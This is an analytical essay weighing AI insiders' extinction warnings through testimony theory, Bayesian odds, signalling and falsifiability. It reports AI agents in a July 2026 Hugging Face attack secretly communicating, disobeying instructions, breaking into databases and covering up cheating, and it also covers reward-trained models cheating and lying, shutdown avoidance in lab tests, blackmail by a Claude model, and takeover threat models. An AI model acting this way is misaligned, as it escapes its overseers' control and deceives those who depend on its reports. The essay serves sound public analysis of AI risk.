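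The two writers in Breakthrough Journal agree with Seymour that today's agents have no will of their own, but they find this less reassuring. They cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents communicated secretly, disobeyed instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Software without a will had behaved in ways its makers did not want. Such behaviour is still far from causing human extinction, and Seymour may be right that the further steps require a kind of purpose that no machine has. Engineers and philosophers can debate that question without first establishing who would benefit from the answer.

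## The insiders' view: a danger reported by people placed to see it

People in frontier laboratories work with new models months before anyone else, so if AI is becoming dangerous, they should be among the first to notice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report of 24 November that drew on more than two dozen sources. According to that report, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. People inside both companies are also debating whether to train new ones at all. But most of the argument that AI could end human life is already public.

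### The argument in five steps

Paul Christiano gave the fullest recent version in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped to invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, published the lectures with an introduction. With some points from other insiders, his version expands the earlier outline of the argument into five steps, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

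1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody directly chooses a system's aims. The evidence for this is public.
2. The systems are quickly becoming more capable. The evidence is mostly public, except for what unreleased models can do.
3. AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, which could speed up progress further. The companies hold much of the evidence, and the forecast is an inference from it.
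4. Nobody has an accepted method for making a superintelligence safe. Outsiders can see this about as well as insiders can.
5. A system that outmatches people and does not share their aims could end human control, or human life. This is an inference.

Nate Soares told Mounk in the interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that programmers can usually trace a fault in a conventional program to a line of code and correct it, but that a modern AI model has no such line. Developers understand the training procedure that adjusts the trillions of numbers inside a model until it can hold a conversation, but they cannot tell from those numbers why it threatened a reporter. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a similar point at a conference in New Delhi, covered in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. He said "we haven't built AI like that"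 in response to the assumption some people make that whoever builds an AI system understands it as an engineer understands a bridge.

Developers can still influence a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they score what it does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. But a score only approximates what they want, just as a teacher who marks only the final answer will give full marks to a pupil who copied it. According to Christiano, this training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. This is good evidence that training can fail to produce the behaviour developers want, but much weaker evidence that a model will acquire aims hostile to people. Soares concedes that models have tried to avoid shutdown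 only in "somewhat contrived lab conditions".

To show how fast AI is improving, Christiano argued that the mathematical advances it had made possible in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Mathematicians can check the proofs, though they may dispute the comparison. It is harder to judge how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Christiano expects machine-learning research to follow, because the two fields are alike and AI companies are investing heavily in automating their own research. He admits that machine learning is messier and that a shortage of computing power could hold it back.

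AI already contributes to its own development. The research organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tasks as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to build them (The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors (Hindustan Times, *Extinction in few years*). The wait would be pointless if new models were not normally used for this work. But outsiders cannot tell from this evidence whether the gains will keep compounding or reach a bottleneck, and insiders, who have better data, also have to extrapolate.

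Some sceptics accept that no method exists for making a superintelligence safe. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that none of the safety work sponsored by people who fear extinction has led to a demonstrated solution. Bilal Chughtai, who left Google DeepMind in July, thinks researchers have a very limited understanding of how to train a system to want what people want, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All*. His former colleague Josh Engels accepts that safe recursive self-improvement could bring enormous benefits, but says nobody yet knows how to achieve it. A company with a reliable method would have every reason to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is evidence that none exists, though researchers may still find one in time. Present models are less worrying. In August, Anthropic rated the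 risk that its own would get out of control as "low", up from "very low", according to The Indian Express' *We need more time* (2026).

Christiano's account of how people could lose control depends on the advantages he expects future AI systems to have in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. His closest real example is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which he thinks followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But he says the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. A real takeover would require at least that ambition. The attack is therefore better evidence that AI agents can work together and evade their supervisors than that they would try to take over.

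### How far the insiders differ

Insiders who accept most of this argument give very different estimates of the chance of human extinction. Some of these estimates come from video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published in autumn 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI systems' abilities and motivations. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

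Other estimates come from posts, lectures and press interviews. *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026) gives Evan Hubinger's estimate. *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (Webtekno, 2026) reports Christiano's figures, which he admits are subjective judgements, not the output of a model. *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (The Brussels Times) summarises what Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has invested in Anthropic, told the BBC. Eli Lifland co-founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI from outside the laboratories.

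| Who | When (2026) | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | above 10% | Abraham and Kalia |
| Paul Christiano | September | catastrophic loss of human control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | Webtekno |
| Geoffrey Irving | autumn | human extinction | none reported | about 50% | SMARTmania |
| Neel Nanda | autumn | human extinction | none reported | at least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
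| Alex Turner | October | AI kills humanity | 10 years | one in three | NDTV |
| Paul Christiano | November | AI takeover, if laboratories build as fast as they can | 3 years | about 50% | Webtekno |
| Eli Lifland | November | humanity no longer controls its future | 3 to 12 months | "very worried", no figure | The Business Times |
| Jaan Tallinn | December | human extinction, if nobody acts | a few years | expects it, no figure | The Brussels Times |

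Hubinger's and Turner's figures are both for the death of everyone within ten years, so they can be compared directly, and Turner's is up to about three times as high. Christiano's figures are for an AI takeover, in which, for example, AI has overpowered governments and gives the orders that people used to give. Many people might survive that. He does expect deaths, since he told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, where he was speaking, so his remark implies a lifetime risk of roughly that size.

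Several of the estimates also depend on what people do next. Christiano's 50% applies if laboratories build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Webtekno reported his September figures without that condition, so the rise from 15% to 50% need not mean that he changed his mind. Turner said of his one in three, "It depends on what we do next." Tallinn was answering a question about what would happen if nobody stopped AI from escaping human control, but Hindustan Times also quoted him as saying, without that condition, that he expected extinction in the next few years. A reader who saw only that quotation would mistake advice to act for a prediction that everyone is doomed.

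Some insiders offer no figure. Engels wrote that he did not know the exact probability of immense harm within five years but thought it high enough to make AI the world's most important problem. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly asked whether things were moving too fast and answered that he was "honestly not sure". Clark's doubt is harder to turn into a headline than Irving's coin-toss estimate, so the public probably hears less from insiders like him.

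The people who agree to speak are not a representative sample of laboratory employees. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people for its interviews through personal contacts, that those with something to say were the most willing to take part, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. SMARTmania counted 12 published interviews out of 22 recorded, and only one of the 12 people, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. If the laboratories had 5,000 employees between them and only one in fifty feared extinction, that would still be 100 people, more than enough for 22 frightening interviews.

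Employees who are afraid may also keep quiet to protect their jobs or their shares, which could skew the selection the other way. The interviews show that some well-informed people hold the belief, but not how common it is. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of the twelve, told viewers to distrust what she said because the laboratory paid her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

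### From a hostile system to the last survivor

Gary Marcus published his objection two days after Coxon resigned. He thinks at least some people at these companies sincerely fear extinction, and that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He argues that even if they were, and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how a motive and superior intelligence would lead to the death of every human. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks the people who warn of extinction underrate humanity and know nothing about war, although they are in effect predicting one.

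The missing explanation matters because humanity is hard to wipe out. People live on every continent, and some depend very little on power grids or international trade. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe could kill billions and still fall short of extinction. A system able to wreck the world's institutions would need another way to reach the survivors.

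Marcus regards Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the best attempt to supply one, though he finds it unconvincing. Soares told Mounk that if anyone builds a superintelligence, the most likely result is "literally everybody on the planet dying". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one can predict this result without knowing how it would happen, just as someone playing the best chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. They also argue that no refuge would be safe. Even if a superintelligence hated no one, it would use energy and raw materials for its own purposes, and its factories and power plants would spread until the planet was uninhabitable. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who might build a rival.

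The book does argue for the step that Marcus says is missing, but its comparison with chess assumes both players start with the same pieces. A program that began without its queen and both rooks would probably lose to a strong amateur. A new superintelligence would begin in a world where people own the factories, power stations and weapons, and nobody knows how much intelligence it would take to overcome that disadvantage. The argument also requires a system whose aims lead it to expand without limit. A system with more modest aims, or with even a little concern for people, might take control and leave most people alive.

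Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 paper helps to show where this disagreement lies. In engineering, a failure-mode analysis lists the ways a system can fail and the consequences of each. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the idea loosely to AI and do not estimate a probability of extinction. In one of their chains, a hazardous process involving AI has real-world effects that spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. The result is permanent only if efforts to survive and rebuild also fail. They insist that each link needs its own evidence, because proving that AI can cause serious harm does not establish that nobody could recover from it.

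They distinguish observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes, which have the least direct evidence. AI systems already use tools and carry out long series of actions with varying supervision, and research on accidents has shown how failures spread through connected networks. The attack on Hugging Face also counts as an observation, since it had real effects on a company. Predictions about how much freedom and authority people will give future systems, and whether safeguards will keep up, are extrapolations. Christiano's forecast of a takeover depends on them. No one has observed anything close to a disaster that people could neither stop nor recover from.

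The paper also contains a formula for the overall risk, which in simplified notation is:

P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that, after a catastrophe, people avoid all three permanent disasters: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a permanent disaster without such a catastrophe at 2%. If the first thinks Q is 95%, her total chance of a permanent disaster is 20% × 5% + 2%, or 3%. If the second thinks Q is 50%, his total is 20% × 50% + 2%, or 12%. His total is four times hers, even though they agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

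Marcus mainly objects that the warnings greatly underrate the chance that some people would survive. This objection hardly affects the last term in the formula. People could hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a good reason, until they had no practical way to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as an existential outcome if it is permanent, even if everyone stays alive and prosperous. It would not require a war, so humanity's skill at fighting wars would not prevent it. Marcus's objection therefore counts heavily against the extinction estimates of Hubinger, Irving, Nanda, Turner and Tallinn, but much less against Christiano's and Lifland's fears about losing control.

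## How much an insider's word should count

People learn most of what they know about distant places and difficult sciences from what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony, and they disagree about how much a listener must know about a speaker before believing her. Tyler Burge thinks people may accept any claim they understand unless they have a stronger reason to reject it. John Hardwig thinks a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, because he lacks the expert's reasons.

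In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered both views and asked what a novice can find out about a speaker without becoming an expert. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A general rule of trusting speakers also fails when experts contradict each other, as Evan Hubinger and Gary Marcus did over extinction in September 2026, because nobody can consistently believe both.

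### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things that can help a novice choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. All five apply to Jacob Coxon's resignation.

A novice can seldom check an expert's arguments, because they depend on premises that only experts can assess, but he can notice whether one side answers the other's points. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that the interviewer didn't ask Coxon whether he had anything more, since anyone who read the news could have told the same story. Ball also reports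 an answer from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

A layperson can follow this exchange. Mitchell's points count against the idea that the system was beyond human control, but they don't change the fact that it attacked a company nobody had told it to attack. The sceptics have the stronger argument so far about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, because Ball asked where the number came from and Hubinger had published no calculation. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick and polished answers, which may only show that a speaker has practised.

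Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because the people who award them are certifying that a candidate has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. Two leading laboratories hired Coxon to train models, which is good evidence that he can do that work, but neither was certifying his judgement about the fate of humanity. The American senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that one would have to be a "moron" to ignore such experts, and he mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize. Ball replies that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay the scientists who study the mind.

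On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies fund studies of their most promising drugs, but readers should still discount a favourable result from a company-funded study.

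Coxon no longer had a stake in Anthropic's share price, but he told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI. It is hard to tell whether he stands to gain or lose from his warning, which could attract investors or lead governments to slow the industry down. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic when he wrote that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, an admission few employers would welcome. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious than one person's financial interest, because outsiders can hardly detect it. A research community competing for money may habitually overstate its evidence, and alignment researchers receive more funding when people believe AI is dangerous.

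Goldman considers a track record perhaps the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Her successes are stronger evidence if each question had many possible answers, since anyone can guess right when there are only two.

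Ball thinks the AI industry's record of prediction is poor. Coxon, at 27, has hardly any public record. But his resignation posts contained predictions, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ published at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that there would soon be superhuman systems able to hack anything, transform any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources. In a few years, people with no training in machine learning will be able to judge whether he was right.

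### Ten warnings, or one warning ten times

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19, and an insider then warns of it. Suppose also that such an insider would give the warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. These invented figures describe a witness who is somewhat informative and often wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 19 and the probability to about 9.5%.

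If ten insiders give the warning and each reached the conclusion independently, the listener multiplies the odds by 2 ten times. The combined ratio is 1,024, so the odds become 1,024 to 19 and the probability is about 98%. But if nine of them are repeating what the first one told them, the ratio is still 2 and the probability is still 9.5%.

Goldman proves the second result for a guru and his followers. He asks how likely a follower is to agree with the guru when the guru is right, and how likely when the guru is wrong:

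ratio added by a second witness = chance that she agrees with the first if the danger is real ÷ chance that she agrees with the first if it is not

A blind follower agrees with the guru every time, whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 divided by 1 and the listener learns nothing from her agreement. The ratio is still 1 if she agrees with him 40% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, a second witness must be more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong.

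She can do this by using her own evidence, as a second eyewitness or a second laboratory does. Or she can listen to the first witness's reasons, look hard for objections he had not considered, and agree only after finding that they fail. Colleagues in one company often do something like the second. Coxon worked on pretraining, Hubinger on alignment and Samuel Marks on oversight, so each was in a position to notice mistakes the others might miss. But they all worked for Anthropic, where they could see many of the same internal results and hear the same arguments, so a flaw in those could mislead all of them. Similar people may also choose the same employer. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first helped draw Coxon there.

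Colleagues' warnings therefore usually add something, but much less than independent ones. Suppose that once the first insider has given his warning, each of the other nine would join in with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it were not. Each of their warnings then has a ratio of only about 1.14. All ten warnings together have a ratio of about 6.7, which brings the listener's estimate of the probability of danger to 26%.

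The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener with no evidence about whether experts formed their views independently may assume that they did and count them. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same few leaders. His position seems right for AI safety, a small field in which many people have read the same books and worked at the same few organisations. The letter that more than a thousand laboratory employees signed in July 2026 could therefore be weaker evidence than the agreement of a few specialists from different countries and disciplines who had worked the problem out separately.

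So far the listener has ignored everyone who kept quiet. In the example, an insider stays silent with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of about 0.57. If twenty insiders formed independent opinions and only ten warned, the ten silences cancel most of the evidence from the ten warnings, and the probability that the danger is real is about 17%. If thirty formed opinions and ten warned, it falls below 0.1%. It falls this low despite the ten warnings because, if there were no danger, the listener should still expect nine of the thirty to warn on average.

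| What happened | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One insider gives a warning | 2 | 9.5% |
| Ten give independent warnings | 1,024 | 98% |
| Ten repeat one shared source | 2 | 9.5% |
| Ten colleagues partly influence one another | 6.7 | 26% |
| Ten of twenty independent insiders give warnings | 3.8 | 17% |
| Ten of thirty independent insiders give warnings | 0.014 | under 0.1% |

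Someone who hears ten warnings on the news usually doesn't know how many insiders could have given one. Insiders who aren't alarmed have little reason to say so publicly, and journalists would have little reason to report it if they did. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that the September posts got so much coverage "because these kinds of things always do".

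If Coxon is right about what senior people say in private, many of those who keep quiet are alarmed too, so it would be a mistake to count them as unalarmed. A secret ballot of all the technical staff would be more useful than another ten resignations, because it would count both the alarmed and the unalarmed, and staff could answer honestly without repercussions.

### Talk that costs nothing

A warning is what economists call cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker is better informed but wants something slightly different. They found that the speaker will in effect report only a rough category, and that under certain assumptions the listener learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

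Suppose, as a simplified case, that a danger could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The public has no idea of the level and wants its response to match it exactly. A researcher knows the level but wants the response to be 10 points above it. If the public believed exact figures, she would add 10 to hers. The public would expect this and subtract 10, she would then add more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

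The insider can still credibly send two rough messages. She calls the danger "mild" if it is below 30 and "serious" if it is above. The public responds at the average of the range she reports, which is 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, she would like a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so she does not mind which message she sends. Below 30 she prefers a response of 15, and above 30 she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie. But if she wanted the public to respond 25 points more strongly than it would choose to, even these two messages would not be credible, and the public should ignore her.

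According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same thing, and nothing when their interests are directly opposed. Coxon wanted a slowdown and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models. Listeners who would want the same if the danger were real can learn a good deal from him. But if they think he would favour a slowdown at a much lower level of danger than they would, they should take his warning to mean that the danger is serious, without reading much into the details.

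In practice, most people who issue warnings would face some consequences for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying has no consequences, to settings where speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie. Hubinger and Marks are somewhere in between. Nobody can check what they privately believe, but they wrote under their own names, and their colleagues would know if they misrepresented the mood at work.

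### What Coxon's lost equity shows

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe what it conveys. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how education can inform employers even if it teaches nothing useful. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would need to put in effort worth 1.5 to raise his wage by 1, so he does not bother. A more productive worker gets the education because she gains the same raise for effort worth only 0.75. The employer can now tell them apart, but only because the effort differed, since otherwise both would have made the same choice.

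Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months and that equity there vests after six months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Axios contrasted him with researchers who had resigned from Google over safety after years there, and whose shares had presumably vested.

Leaving is a signal in Spence's sense only if it was a smaller sacrifice for a sincere man than it would have been for a cynic. It probably was. Spence counts psychological burdens, and somebody who thinks he is helping to build a lethal machine suffers by staying. He also expects less from his shares, because he thinks there is a fair chance he will die before he can spend the money. A cynic who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the equity and then posted the same warning.

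Sincerity is the simplest explanation of what Coxon did, though he may have disliked the job or expected the sacrifice to make him famous. His post had more than 115 million views by the evening after he published it. Some people might value that fame more than the shares, but fame on that scale is hard to predict.

An insider's sincerity adds less weight to a warning than it may seem. In the earlier example, an insider comes to believe in the danger 60% of the time if it is real and 30% of the time if it is not. If one in five of the insiders who do not believe in the danger would warn of it anyway, for money or attention, warnings come 68% of the time if the danger is real and 44% of the time if it is not. A warning is then about 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and a listener who thought the danger 5% likely should raise that to 7.5%. If the insider proves that he means it by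 giving up a fortune, the ratio returns to 2 and the listener's estimate should rise to 9.5%.

In this example, no sacrifice by the insider, however great, could raise the listener's estimate above 9.5%, because a sacrifice is evidence only that the insider believes in the danger. It doesn't make the insider's beliefs more accurate. Martyrs have died for religions that contradict one another, so some of them must have died for false beliefs.

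### When a speaker shows no evidence

Coxon's critics noticed that he had revealed hardly anything new. They might reason that if he had strong evidence, he would have shown it. Milgrom (1981) formalizes this reasoning in *Good News and Bad News*, using a salesman who knows how good his product is and can show or hide his evidence but cannot fake it. If he hides something, the buyer assumes the worst.

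To see why, imagine that products have quality scores from 1 to 5 and that a seller can prove his score at no cost. The seller with a 5 will show it, since otherwise buyers will take his product for an average one. The best product with an undisclosed score is then a 4, so its seller will show his score to distinguish himself from the sellers with 3s, 2s and 1s. The sellers with 3s and then 2s do the same, in a process economists call unravelling, until only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his score.

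Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of evidence. The salesman shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he saw. Similarly, if Coxon used his few minutes in a CNN interview to describe a hack that newspapers had already reported, a viewer might conclude that he knew of nothing more alarming.

This conclusion depends on Milgrom's assumptions that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back and that showing the evidence is free. According to teaching slides from Duke University (2025), silence no longer implies the worst news if disclosure is costly or if the speaker may have no private information. Disclosure can harm an insider or others in several ways. He may have signed a confidentiality agreement and risk a lawsuit. His evidence may consist of private conversations, which he cannot describe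 fully without exposing colleagues who trusted him. The evidence may also be dangerous to publish. A responsible insider who had seen a model work out how to make a virus more contagious would keep the details to himself, and he would have more reason to do so if the discovery were more dangerous.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an insider has strong secret evidence. An insider without such evidence has none to show, so he always stays silent. If an insider who had it would still stay silent 10% of the time, silence has a ratio of 0.1 and, by the odds formula, the listener's estimate falls from 50% to 9%. If a contract or a danger to the public would keep him silent 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 44%.

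An insider with no evidence can make the same excuses. They are more believable when he says what kind of evidence he has, why he cannot publish it and who could safely inspect it. A company has less of an excuse than its employees, because it can release them from their contracts and publish its own test results. If its executives tell the public that unreleased models are frightening and then show no evidence, the disclosure argument applies to them more strongly than to Coxon. It applies equally to a company that calls its models safe without publishing the tests.

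### What shelters, jobs and investments reveal

Building a bunker is weak evidence that a billionaire expects a catastrophe, and continuing to build AI is weak evidence that a researcher doesn't expect one. People often draw these conclusions because they treat actions as better evidence of belief than words.

A shelter is worth its price if

chance of disaster × chance that the shelter saves its owner × share of his fortune he would give to be saved > share of his fortune that it costs

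A billionaire who builds a shelter reveals little about how likely he thinks a disaster is, because the shelter costs him so little of his fortune. Suppose it costs 0.1% of what he owns and would save him in half of all disasters, and he would give half of what he owns to be saved. It is then worth buying if the chance of a disaster over the building's life, perhaps thirty years, is above 0.1% ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.4%. He would build it whether he put the risk at 1% or at 60%. On the same assumptions, a family that spent 10% of its savings on a shelter would need to put the risk above 40%, so its purchase would reveal much more.

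Even 0.4% is too high an estimate for any single danger, since the same shelter is useful in a war, an epidemic or a kidnapping. If no refuge would be safe from a hostile superintelligence, a shelter isn't worth buying as protection against one, however likely that danger is. Bunkers are therefore slight evidence that rich people worry about disasters that some people would survive, and hardly any evidence about extinction.

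An insider's investments are even weaker evidence of whether they fear extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will be dead in ten years. She might expect AI shares to triple in value if the world survives, and government bonds to grow by half. Extinction would make both worthless, so the risk gives her no reason to prefer bonds, though it might give her a reason to spend her money now. If a pound in ten years is worth as much to her as a pound today, she should stop buying the bonds when her estimate of extinction passes one in three, and the AI shares when it passes two in three. Jaan Tallinn can therefore hold a stake in Anthropic and fear extinction without contradicting himself, and a researcher who puts the risk at 10% can sensibly pay into a pension.

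The same kind of calculation applies to people who keep building AI. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks her resignation would reduce that risk by one part in ten thousand. By staying, she adds 1 in 100,000 to her own chance of dying, which many people would accept for a well-paid and interesting job. If her estimate were 50%, staying would add 1 in 20,000, and many people would accept that too. So a selfish researcher might keep her job at almost any estimate of the risk.

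An unselfish insider has to count the risk to everyone else. A risk of 1 in 100,000 to 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, and no salary could justify that. If she stays, she probably thinks that someone worse would replace her, or that her own work makes the outcome safer. Her decision is then evidence of what she believes about her influence, but tells us hardly anything about how large she thinks the danger is. Companies reason in the same way. Anthropic's leaders would carry on if they thought their involvement lowered the risk from 20% to 19%, and they would also carry on if they thought it lowered the risk from 90% to 89%.

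The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart. He also disputed the reasoning of those at Anthropic who had, and told Axios there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pressing on. He has a point, since people who enjoy their work and are well paid for it have a strong motive to believe the world is safer with them in the job.

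### Where the insiders' knowledge stops

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows a substantial number of truths in a field and can use them to answer new questions in it. Knowing slightly more than everyone else isn't enough if everyone else knows almost nothing. By this definition, there are experts on training models, but there may be none on how a society would respond to a superintelligence.

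Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that expert opinion deserves much weight even within the expert's own field, because experts are prone to much the same biases as novices and their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements. This is too sweeping to apply to everything an insider says. Coxon's statement that models recognise when people are testing them is close to an observation, and he had far more opportunity to make it than most people. But Mizrahi's doubts do apply to forecasts of events nobody has experienced, and the last steps of the extinction argument are such forecasts.

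A listener can allow for this by dividing the claim in two. The 5% he started with might be a 25% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, multiplied by a 20% chance that everyone dies if they do. Suppose that insiders know a great deal about the first part and no more than anyone else about the second. One warning with a ratio of 2 raises the first part from 25% to 40%, and the chance of extinction from 5% to 8%. If the ratio were 10, the first part would rise to 77% and the chance of extinction to about 15%. Even if the insiders somehow proved that people would lose control, their evidence could not raise the chance of extinction above 20%. The earlier calculation, in which ten independent warnings produced 98%, treated each insider as a witness to the whole claim. To revise the second part, the listener would have to consult people who study wars, epidemics, famines and the collapse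 of states.

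## Whether an extinction claim can be tested before the event

Insiders can report how today's models behave, but their word is weak evidence on whether everyone would die. The obvious way to test that claim is to build a superintelligence, but if the warning is right, nobody would survive to record the result. Some critics go further and argue that no observation could count against the theory behind the warnings.

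### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. All three are founders of Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate human work, and they begin by remarking that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the critics being wrong, so their argument needs checking.

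Barnett and his co-authors criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they consider the nearest thing to a standard text. The chapter arguing that present training methods will give AIs preferences very different from human ones contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but effectively no research on real models. The critics ask for a theory that predicts something about weaker systems, because they consider one that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

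They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting every observation into their theory afterwards. The two men were writing about alignment long before language models existed but, according to the essay, did not foresee these models or predict that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. When friendly chatbots arrived, they said their theory had always allowed for them. The essay calls their method closer to theology than science because it relies on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that do not exist, and ends in a choice between alignment and extinction.

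Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real systems, including blackmail by a Claude model, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, and conversations that drove users into delusion. They think systems with "alien drives" would be expected to behave this way. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are recognisably human vices, and so are evidence against alien drives. They add that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI plotting to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use AI every day rarely, if ever, catch it doing so.

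That answer is hard to reconcile with the essay's title. If the behaviour of real models counts against the theory, the theory makes predictions and is falsifiable. A critic cannot consistently say that the same version of a theory makes no predictions and that its predictions have failed. The charge makes more sense as the historical claim that an early version of the theory led people to expect something that did not happen, and that its supporters then made it vaguer.

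Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, had made the charge more briefly in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" The main reply he had heard was that nobody could prove the disaster wouldn't happen.

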